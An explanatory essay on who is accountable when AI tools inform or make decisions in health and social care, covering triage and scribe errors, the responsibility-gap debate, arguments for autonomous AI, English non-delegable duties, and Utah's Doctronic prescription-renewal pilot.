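# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions in care, and systems designed to recognise their limits

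## What AI does in care, and what it means to be accountable for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in care is software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to produce notes, predictions, advice or decisions about people who are ill or need support. Hospitals use it to read scans and to spot patients who may be getting worse, and councils use it to write up social workers' visits. Practitioners are the doctors, nurses, therapists, pharmacists and social workers who are professionally answerable for someone's care. They work with tools that a care organisation, such as a hospital, clinic, care agency or public body, has often chosen and introduced. A separate developer almost always builds and supplies the tools. Regulators decide which tools may go on sale and which people may practise. When a decision goes wrong, the person who received the care may have questions for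 all of these groups.

### What the software does to the decision

A tool that writes the record leaves every decision to people, but it shapes what they read before they decide. British social workers use such tools to turn home visits and meetings into case notes. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities used one such product in 2025. The tools are appealing because social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the institute's study drew on 39 social workers in 17 local authorities. One of them caught the software recording suicidal thoughts for a client who had never mentioned any, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The time others spent checking their notes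 ranged from minutes to hours.

Other software, usually called decision support, informs a practitioner, who then decides. OpenEvidence, for instance, answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day, according to *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026). Advice can also take the form of a score. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer, which scores radiation, drug treatment and surgery for each patient. Its developers trained it on physicians' past decisions, so a high score shows that earlier doctors tended to choose that treatment for similar patients, not that those patients did well on it.

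Triage software ranks people by urgency or need. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, covers a system that speeds up the transfer of stroke patients between hospitals. Its evaluators measured how long patients stayed in the first hospital before transfer. People ranked lowest have the most to lose from an error, because a practitioner may not see them until much later. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used American algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were and selected far fewer of them for extra care than a corrected version would have.

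Finally, some systems are autonomous, meaning that their output takes effect without a practitioner deciding the individual case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the sale of IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its output is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to repeat the test in twelve months, and no clinician has to read the images.

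A program can pass from one of these uses to another without any change to its code. A risk score is advice while a nurse reads it beside the patient's chart, and it becomes a decision once the hospital lets it reorder the queue. The change can also come slowly, without anyone deciding on it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, describe general-purpose AI tools that aren't certified as medical devices but come to guide treatment through "gradual workflow drift".

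### How many practitioners use it

The most quoted figure for AI use among US doctors is 81%, from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 doctors answered in January and February. The press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents this as the share who "use AI in their practices" and compares it with 38% in 2023. The survey report labels the same number more loosely, as "any awareness or use". It includes the 72% who named at least one use and the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so it is fairer to compare 38% with 72%. That is still close to a doubling in three years, though the list of uses doctors could choose from also grew.

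Doctors use AI mostly for reading and writing. In the same survey, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% to help with diagnosis. (OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of doctors use its product alone every day, which looks high next to the 39%.) Research has focused more on diagnosis. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned diagnosis and 11 concerned administration and documentation, so there is least evidence for some of the most common uses.

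Fewer nurses than doctors use AI at work. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the publisher Elsevier, found that 41% of nurses and 57% of doctors did so. The survey covered 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*. The only figures for British social workers come from polls. Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reports that 30% of 861 practitioners used AI in their daily work, up from 21% in a similar poll about a year earlier. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI, the kind that writes text, in their patient-record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues.

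### Cause, moral responsibility, accountability and liability

In the American Medical Association survey, 31% of doctors ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory measures for increasing their trust in AI. But liability is only one of several things people may mean when they ask who was responsible.

They may mean who caused the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and defines a cause as any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, nearly every harm has many causes, including people, machines and events, and calling someone a cause does not mean blaming them. In practice, cause and blame are hard to keep separate. NHS England, which leads the English health service, has advised people who investigate patient-safety incidents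 to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame.

Moral responsibility takes more than causing. On the conditions that Porter and colleagues set out, a person is morally responsible for a harm who helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty, or of the care and respect that people owe one another. Software can cause harm and can have tasks, but in their view it has no duties and bears no moral responsibility, since it cannot choose to act otherwise. (Philosophers dispute whether this leaves some harms for which nobody is responsible.)

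Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone else and to face the consequences if it was wrong. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) draws on a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which an actor must justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. In care, the forum may be a hospital inquiry, a professional regulator or a court. A doctor can be accountable for a death without being to blame for it, because even a doctor who did everything right must explain what happened.

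Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It arises in several ways:

- **Negligence.** The injured person must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonable practitioner would have done in the same circumstances), and so caused harm within the scope of that duty.
- **Product liability.** A producer pays for the harm that a defective product does. In its strict form, the injured person need not prove that the producer was careless.
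- **Vicarious liability.** An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work. As *What's my role?* (2024) points out, this kind of responsibility requires no causal contribution, so the party that pays may have had no part in the harm.

### A patient with chest pain

An invented case shows how these differ. A woman of 54 arrives at an emergency department in the evening with tightness in her chest and an ache in her back. A nurse enters her symptoms, age, pulse and blood pressure into a triage tool, which rates her "not urgent". The nurse accepts the rating. Three hours later a doctor finds that she is having a heart attack, and by then part of her heart muscle has died.

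The rating was a false negative because the tool missed a condition that was present. A false positive is the opposite error, in which the tool flags a condition that is absent. Suppose the developer had tested the tool on 1,000 people with chest pain, 50 of whom were having heart attacks. It rated 45 of the 50 as urgent and missed 5, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it catches, was 90%. It also rated 190 of the other 950 people as urgent, and those were the false positives.

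The tool looks better than that to the nurse using it. It rated 765 people "not urgent" and was wrong about 5 of them, or one in 153. A nurse who sees eight such ratings a week would encounter a miss about once every nineteen weeks, and might never hear of it, because the heart attack is discovered on another ward. Seeing so few errors strengthens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The developer could make the tool more cautious by lowering the threshold for "urgent", but this might catch only 48 of the 50 heart attacks while doubling the false alarms to 380, and patients having heart attacks would then wait in a much longer urgent queue.

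The parties stood in very different positions that evening:

| Party | What they knew | What they chose | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The woman was pale and sweating. Nobody had told the nurse that the tool missed more women than men. | Accepted the rating after about a minute. | Overruled it and asked for a heart tracing at once. |
| Hospital | Staff had reported two earlier misses, both in women. | Bought the tool to shorten queues, ran no test on its own patients, put one nurse on triage, and required a written reason for every override. | Warned staff, added a second nurse, or ordered a heart tracing for everyone with chest pain. |
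| Developer | In its test the tool missed 4 of 20 heart attacks in women and 1 of 30 in men. | Published only the overall 90%. | Disclosed the difference or corrected it before sale. |
| Regulator | The overall 90%. | Authorised the tool without asking for results by sex. | Required those results, and reports of missed cases after sale. |
| Patient | Her own symptoms. She did not know that software had set her place in the queue. | Described the pain and waited. | Very little, beyond returning to the desk if the pain grew worse. |

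Whether any of them caused the harm depends first on whether quicker treatment would have saved the muscle. If it would have, the rating, the nurse's acceptance of it, the hospital's staffing and the developer's silence may all count as causes. If the muscle had already died when she walked in, the delay did not cause that damage, and a negligence claim for it would fail however careless everyone had been.

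More of the blame belongs to the developer and the hospital's managers than to the nurse, because they had months to act on a danger they already had in writing. The nurse came last and had the clearest chance to step in, with a pale, sweating patient in view, but had only a minute and lacked the most important fact. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty attached to a role should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with the role's other duties. A duty to catch the tool's errors single-handed, with a queue waiting and a form to fill in for each override, meets neither condition.

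All of them are accountable, but to different bodies. The nurse answers to the hospital and a professional regulator, the hospital to its inspectors, and the developer to the authority that licenses devices. Bagave and colleagues find no governing body that oversees the whole chain. In this case, the nurse's regulator might never see the developer's results for women, and the device authority might never learn that one nurse was covering triage alone.

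A claimant could seek compensation from the hospital for its own negligence or the nurse's, and from the developer for a defective product. Who is liable depends largely on the country and the contracts. Bleher and Braun note that in Germany the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may have to answer for a poor outcome. The practitioner is often the easiest to sue, which is one reason the party that pays may not be the party to blame.

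*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that clinicians and software developers should agree how they share responsibility before anyone uses a tool on patients. Otherwise, clinicians are likely to bear an unjust share. For the chest-pain tool, the agreement would have had to specify who tells the nurses about the tool's known weaknesses and who collects the cases it misses. The hospital would also have had to sign, because neither the nurse nor the developer could have put a second person on triage.

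## Whether responsibility for care can be delegated to software

In the chest-pain case, the nurse relied on a program's rating. If a healthcare assistant had done part of the triage instead, nursing rules would have determined who was responsible for what. The American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), whose members license US nurses, set out such rules in their *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019).

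### How delegation works between people

A nurse who delegates a task remains accountable for the patient overall, and for the decision to delegate, the instructions, the supervision and the check on the result. The person who accepts the task is accountable for doing it correctly. British nurses have similar duties under the Code of their regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC). According to the NMC's *What went wrong at Gosport?*, they may delegate only tasks within the other person's competence and must confirm that the outcome meets the required standard.

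Guidelines from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing say nurses may not delegate anything that needs clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decision making. NIPEC, the nursing practice and education council in Northern Ireland, lists prescribing and detention under mental health law among the duties that nobody may delegate, though a pilot in Utah already lets software renew some prescriptions. A nurse can pass full responsibility for a patient to another nurse, as happens when a shift ends, but the American guidelines call this a "handoff" rather than delegation, and it requires another licensed professional to receive the patient.

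The guidelines concern people, so applying them to software is an analogy, but it shows where software differs from an assistant:

| Condition | How an assistant meets it | Whether software can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Trains for the task and passes a test of skill, which the employer repeats. | Yes. A developer can test it on thousands of cases, though the results may not hold for another hospital's patients or after an update. |
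| A stable patient | Notices a change and tells the nurse. | Partly. It can raise an alarm about the data it receives, but a triage form may have no box for "pale and sweating". |
| Clear instructions | Asks questions when something is unclear. | Partly. A chatbot can ask questions, and a simple risk score cannot. |
| Acceptance | Agrees to do the task, or refuses it as beyond their competence. | No. A developer can build it to withhold some answers, but it cannot undertake to do anything. |
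| Supervision | Works with a nurse who is available to step in. | Sometimes. Nobody can step in if the output takes effect before anyone sees it. |
| No clinical judgement | Takes a temperature and leaves the nurse to decide what it means. | Only for tasks such as transcription. Tools that diagnose, rank or recommend treatment fail. |
| Answering for the task | Explains what happened and may face discipline. | No. |

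Better software could do more to meet the conditions on competence and communication, but greater accuracy would not enable it to accept a task or answer for it. An assistant who takes on work beyond their training has broken a duty, and a patient can demand an explanation from them. When software does the same work, nobody holds the delegate's responsibilities, so a person or an organisation has to take them on.

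That person does not have to be the nurse. The guidelines let nurses decide whether to delegate, and a nurse who thinks it unsafe does the task personally. The triage nurse had no such choice, because the hospital had bought the tool and built the queue around it. ANA and NCSBN also require employers to decide which tasks staff may delegate, check competence, keep the test results on file and act on reported incidents. The hospital in the example did not test the tool on its own patients or act on two reported misses, so it would have breached these duties even if the tool had been a human assistant.

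Professional bodies have so far kept the practitioner in charge. The ANA's 2026 report on AI makes nurses the "final accountable decision-makers", according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. The NMC (2026), which is revising the British Code, planned to consult from September to December on changes covering professional accountability and the safe use of AI, and intends to publish the new Code in autumn 2027.

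### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some harms nobody can properly take the missing delegate's place. The argument, which Giubilini (2025) reconstructs in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, goes roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have known how it would come about and had enough control to influence it.
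2. A learning machine can change its own rules while it operates, so its developer can neither predict nor control what it will do.
3. The doctor who uses it does not know the rules either, and so cannot explain a mistake or prevent it.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because it has no values of its own to act on and blame or punishment means nothing to it.
5. Some harms that such machines cause are therefore harms for which nobody is responsible.

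One of Matthias's examples is a program for diagnosing lung cancer that misses few cancers but raises more false alarms. Healthy patients then suffer worry, expense and the side effects of needless treatment, and Matthias held that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be responsible for this. The example fits the argument poorly, because somebody chose to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed cancers, and could have estimated the number of false alarms even without knowing which patients would get them.

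The second premise doesn't fit much of today's medical software either. Many AI devices are "locked", meaning the developer fixes their rules before sale and changes them only through an update. Opacity is still a problem, because even the developer of a locked program often can't explain why it gave one scan a high score and a similar scan a low one.

In a 2021 article, Daniel Tigard denied that opacity creates a responsibility gap. According to Giubilini, Tigard argues first that doctors who use a tool help cause what follows, and should consider its opacity before using it. He also argues that human decisions are often opaque too. An unconscious bias may influence a doctor's decision, and people still hold that doctor responsible.

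The bioethicist Alex John London had made a similar point about treatments in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. This doesn't excuse careless prescribing. But doctors can learn from trials how well lithium works, and for whom, without knowing why. Likewise, practitioners most need to know how often an AI tool errs and on which patients. The chest-pain nurse lacked that knowledge, but this leaves no gap in responsibility, since the developer had it and could have acted on it.

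Giubilini asks what each side must mean by "responsibility", without deciding whether responsibility gaps exist. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it, whether or not they deserve blame. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation, because drivers have an obligation not to hit people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no explanation, because nobody has a general obligation to guard against hidden vases. Doctors are answerable in the same way as the driver, because preventing harm to patients is part of their job. If an AI tool misses a skin cancer, the doctor who relied on it must explain why, and "it is better at this than I am" may be a good enough explanation.

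People who deny that there is a responsibility gap rely on the distinction between accountability and blame, while those who believe in the gap have to name the standard that nobody met. Lang and colleagues, whom Giubilini discusses, object that a doctor can't fulfil the duty of care just by showing that a tool meets the accepted standard, because the standard may itself be too low. They want clinicians, developers and others to take on responsibility together. Doing so might require more time or money for diagnosis, which only a hospital or a government can provide.

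Together, these arguments leave little room for a gap in accountability where a person makes the final decision. There can be cases where nobody is to blame, but medicine had those long before AI, as when a patient dies of a rare reaction to a correctly prescribed drug. Most writers on the subject also want humans to answer for what software does. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) reviews the ethical literature on AI in radiology and finds strong agreement that responsibility belongs with people and institutions. It also cites a survey of men having prostate scans, who placed responsibility first on hospitals, then on radiologists and then on developers.

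### Meaningful human control

It would be unfair to make practitioners answer for a decision that was only nominally theirs. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier might press a button without understanding what the weapon would do. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it.

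Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to medicine in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*. They use the ethicist Edmund Pellegrino's three questions of clinical judgement: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software helps with the first two. They argue that the third depends on the patient's values and circumstances, and that only someone who can bear moral responsibility may answer it. They propose five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces automation on clinicians, people can trace and explain an output, patients know that AI is involved, and clinicians retain their authority.

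For a practitioner, this means knowing where the tool tends to fail, forming a view of the patient that doesn't depend on it, and being able to say why its output does or doesn't apply. The practitioner also needs time and the freedom to disagree, which the employer has to provide. The chest-pain nurse could technically overrule the tool, but had too little time, information and freedom to have meaningful control.

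In an example from BMJ Future Health (2026), a specialist faces much the same dilemma. An endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Following the tool could mean an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it means writing a justification and, if the tool was right, facing a claim for a delayed diagnosis. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025), a study with 40 participants, reports a similar unease among staff in one English hospital trust. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients while relying on outputs whose basis they often couldn't see.

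Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that AI can't bear clinical responsibility because a program can't understand a duty or be held to one. They also give the reason that AI can't meet a suffering patient face to face. This reason is less convincing, because it would also rule out pathologists, who may never meet the patients whose tissue they examine.

### Parsons and Rodman on owning the risk

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes from a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by two American doctors, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But they argue that, unlike a diagnosis, which is either right or wrong, a treatment plan has no single correct answer, because it settles which risks a particular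 patient should accept.

Guidelines favour a blood thinner for an 88-year-old man whose irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. But if he falls often and fears a serious bleed more than a stroke, a doctor might reasonably not prescribe one. Parsons and Rodman say that "someone must answer for that deviation", which they describe as owning the risk of acting under uncertainty. In their view, clinicians own that risk only if they still reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out. A more accurate program would give the doctor better estimates of the risks of stroke and bleeding, but it would have no stake in the outcome.

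The argument establishes that accuracy and accountability are different. It is weaker on whether patients do better when the decision-maker has something to lose. Parsons and Rodman say that clinicians who know they will answer for the result weigh options differently. This is plausible, but their decisions may not be better, and fear of blame also leads doctors to order tests that patients don't need. A program could take account of the man's dread of bleeding if he or his doctor entered this information, but it could not meet him afterwards and answer for the choice.

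### The case for letting software decide

The strongest challenge to all this is an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI working alone is likely to give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, in the thinking parts of medicine, which they list as taking a history, forming a list of possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect software to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030. If they are right, requiring a human to decide would make some patients sicker and lead to some deaths.

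A doctor's review can improve the results of weak diagnostic software but introduce more errors than it corrects once the software improves. Suppose a program gets 800 of 1,000 diagnoses right. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 80 of the 200 errors, and wrongly overrules about 25 of the correct answers, so the pair gets about 855 right. If the program improves to 950 correct diagnoses and the doctor corrects and overrules at the same rates, the doctor fixes 20 of the 50 errors but wrongly overrules 30 correct answers. The pair then gets 940 right, ten fewer than the program alone.

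Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people did better than AI, but worsened them where AI did better. A later review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. This is a milder finding, since it would mean that the doctors failed to improve accuracy, not that they reduced it.

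The direct comparisons show striking results, but under conditions less like ordinary care. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who worked on 302 of them. A Microsoft system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet to consult. In a randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and more than 56 days with standard care. Adjusting insulin is well suited to automation because it is a narrow task with a clear target, so this result is a poor guide to how AI would perform in the rest of medicine.

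Robert Wachter, a doctor who writes about AI, had suggested that AI does well on facts that somebody has already selected and organised, whereas patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered this objection in a reply that he published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). The reply cites a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online before they saw a doctor. The doctors had access to the AI's recommendations, though they may not have read them, and their own recommendations were worse. The study shows that AI can gather useful facts from patients directly.

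Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Critics still have to answer the published studies on their merits.

### What each side can concede

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, said doctors "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many patients would not, but their preference does not show how many of them would survive if a model treated them.

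Other defenders of human decisions accept a larger role for AI. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that clinicians fail in a professional duty if they refuse, without a good reason, a tool that demonstrably reduces errors. Wachter agrees that doctors may sometimes hinder AI when it has well-chosen facts to work with. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the American College of Physicians opposes AI as a replacement for doctors but would permit autonomous systems in rare cases if the decisions are simple and low in risk and a clinician can always step in.

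Emanuel and colleagues, too, concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that AI can still fail unpredictably, and that nobody can yet delegate surgery or childbirth to it. They also call for new liability rules, which amounts to admitting that better performance doesn't settle who is accountable for a mistake.

The two sides would disagree much less if they separated making a decision from being accountable for it. A hospital could let software adjust insulin without a doctor approving each dose, and still name the people who chose the program, set its limits, watch its results and must explain any harm. Those people would decide on a policy and answer for its consequences, as the managers of a vaccination programme do. Parsons and Rodman would not accept this for the 88-year-old man, because they want a clinician to reason about each such decision. Their argument is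 good when the choice depends on what a patient values, but much weaker for a dose with an agreed target, if a doctor's review only adds delay and error.

### When the task passes and the duty stays

English law already recognises some duties that an organisation keeps even when it hands over the work. Normally, someone who takes reasonable care in choosing an independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's negligence. But if an organisation has a non-delegable duty and gives the task to somebody else who does it carelessly, the organisation is in breach of its own duty.

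The leading case is Woodland v Essex County Council, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2013. In 2000, ten-year-old Annie Woodland suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The council ran the school, but an independent company had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, so the council was not their employer and vicarious liability did not apply. The court held that the council still owed her a non-delegable duty. A High Court judge later found that the teacher and lifeguard had been negligent, which made the council liable.

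Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, described the features that such cases share. The injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent, like a child, patient or care-home resident. An existing relationship places that person in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them. The injured person has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or passes it to others. The defendant has given a contractor a function that is part of the protective duty, along with the control that goes with it. The contractor has performed that function negligently.

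A patient in an emergency department fits the first three features well. If the hospital in the chest-pain case had hired an outside company to run its triage, and the company's staff had carelessly ignored warnings about women, the hospital could not have defended itself by showing that it chose a reputable company.

The duty is harder to apply when software makes the mistake on its own. It requires that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, but it does not guarantee a good result. Because a program can't be negligent, the patient would still have to find a careless person or company behind the error, such as a developer who ignored a weakness or a hospital that failed to test the tool. If everyone had taken reasonable care and the program still missed the heart attack, she would not have a claim under Woodland alone.

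## When software acts without a practitioner's decision

Utah is testing software that makes a decision only a licensed practitioner could make before. Since about the start of 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, a company whose AI questions the patient online, decides whether to renew and sends the order to a pharmacy. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

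### What Doctronic may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", lists 192 drugs. Many are as mild as antihistamines and vitamins, but others are antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and heart failure drugs. The AI may extend a practitioner's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

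A patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal.

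The case goes to a physician instead if Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, or the symptoms suggest that the drug is doing harm. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can too, because each order carries a notice that an AI produced it.

These triggers work only on information that the software has. Four researchers made this point in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, in a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), which reviews the pilot, lists what a full medical record would add: laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, and notes showing that a hospital stopped the drug last month. A patient with failing kidneys may feel well and answer every question honestly,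 and nothing would prompt the software to pass the case on.

The office considered requiring access to patients' records but decided against it. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and write down why any patients decline. It argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue with little review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. The office also cited an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many would have no record to share. It also considered the harm from people not taking their medicines, which published estimates link to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

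The memorandum is less convincing when it says the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug, and doctors need blood tests to prescribe either safely. A few pages later, the office proposes requiring laboratory results before renewals of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The office also wanted Doctronic to ask patients on blood thinners about bruising, bleeding and planned operations, and to send anyone who answered yes to a physician.

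### The laws Utah set aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. For Doctronic, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing made four main concessions, on condition that the company keeps to the agreement:

- The division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice.
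- It will not discipline a practitioner for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, provided the practitioner had no direct contact with the patient or with another provider.
- Under the telehealth rules, the AI counts as having taken a proper history if it follows the agreed questions, and as having met the duty to refer patients if it follows the agreed escalation steps.
- The AI does not have to create a medical record or make one available to the patient.

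The state did not waive federal law or a patient's right to sue the company, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state bodies that arise from the pilot.

The second concession matters most for accountability. If a doctor renews a drug carelessly, the patient can complain to a licensing authority, which can hold the doctor to account. Under the Utah pilot, the renewal still carries a doctor's name, but that doctor has agreed only to be named, and the division has promised not to act. The patient can complain to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can change or cancel the company's agreement at any time, but that office also approved the pilot.

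According to Fortune (2026), Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI and says the policy holds the software to the same legal standards as a doctor. But according to the state's memorandum, the company's terms of service contained a clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If these terms were enforced against a patient, the policy would pay little, because insurance pays only what the insured company owes. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and, for AI renewals, to drop the denial and the cap.

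The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists "terms and conditions updates to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot. But the researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required patients to arbitrate individually. Either the company had not yet changed its terms when the researchers wrote, or it had changed them less than the office wanted.

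### From checking every order to checking a few

Under the agreement, physicians check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5–10%, and the cases that the AI passes on |

The company has described the phases differently. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fortune that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and then a random 10%. The agreement lists nine classes of drug. If those are the categories, physicians would check 2,250 renewals before the last class left phase one, and the AI could be renewing blood pressure drugs on its own while physicians still checked every antidepressant renewal. Fierce Healthcare's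 *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a third version, in which 10% sampling begins in phase two. That would remove the stage in which physicians review every automated renewal afterwards, which is the only full test of the software acting alone.

### The licensing board's objection

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter, dated 20 April 2026, calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). (The Associated Press placed the letter in March, when Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, spoke to the board.) The signatories argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months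 or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of the licensing division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that physicians were still approving every renewal. They added that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Their point about physician approval answers only part of the complaint, because the board was also objecting to the plan's aim of removing that safeguard, which patients still had in April.

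*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the five-member board overseeing the pilot in July was made up of AI specialists, none of them a doctor. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the licensing board, said that he and his colleagues "were essentially told" that they had no say. By August the state had set up a joint working group with the licensing board, and its new advisory group on healthcare AI includes doctors, a pharmacist and a physician assistant.

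Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had been "very conservative" in choosing drugs for the pilot and had left out all injectables for safety. The company hopes to add some injectables, including diabetes drugs, once the system has proved safe. The list no longer includes flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that the state wanted removed, according to its memorandum.

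The FDA, which oversees software that directly affects medical decisions, has not intervened, though some experts think Doctronic is such software. The company regards its AI as practising medicine, which US states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot. If the company is right, it needs only a state waiver, and no authority has to see trial results before launch. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah should have demanded data on refills first. Doctronic said at the start that its AI agreed with clinicians in 99.2% of cases, but that figure came from its own study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care video consultations, a different task from handling refills.

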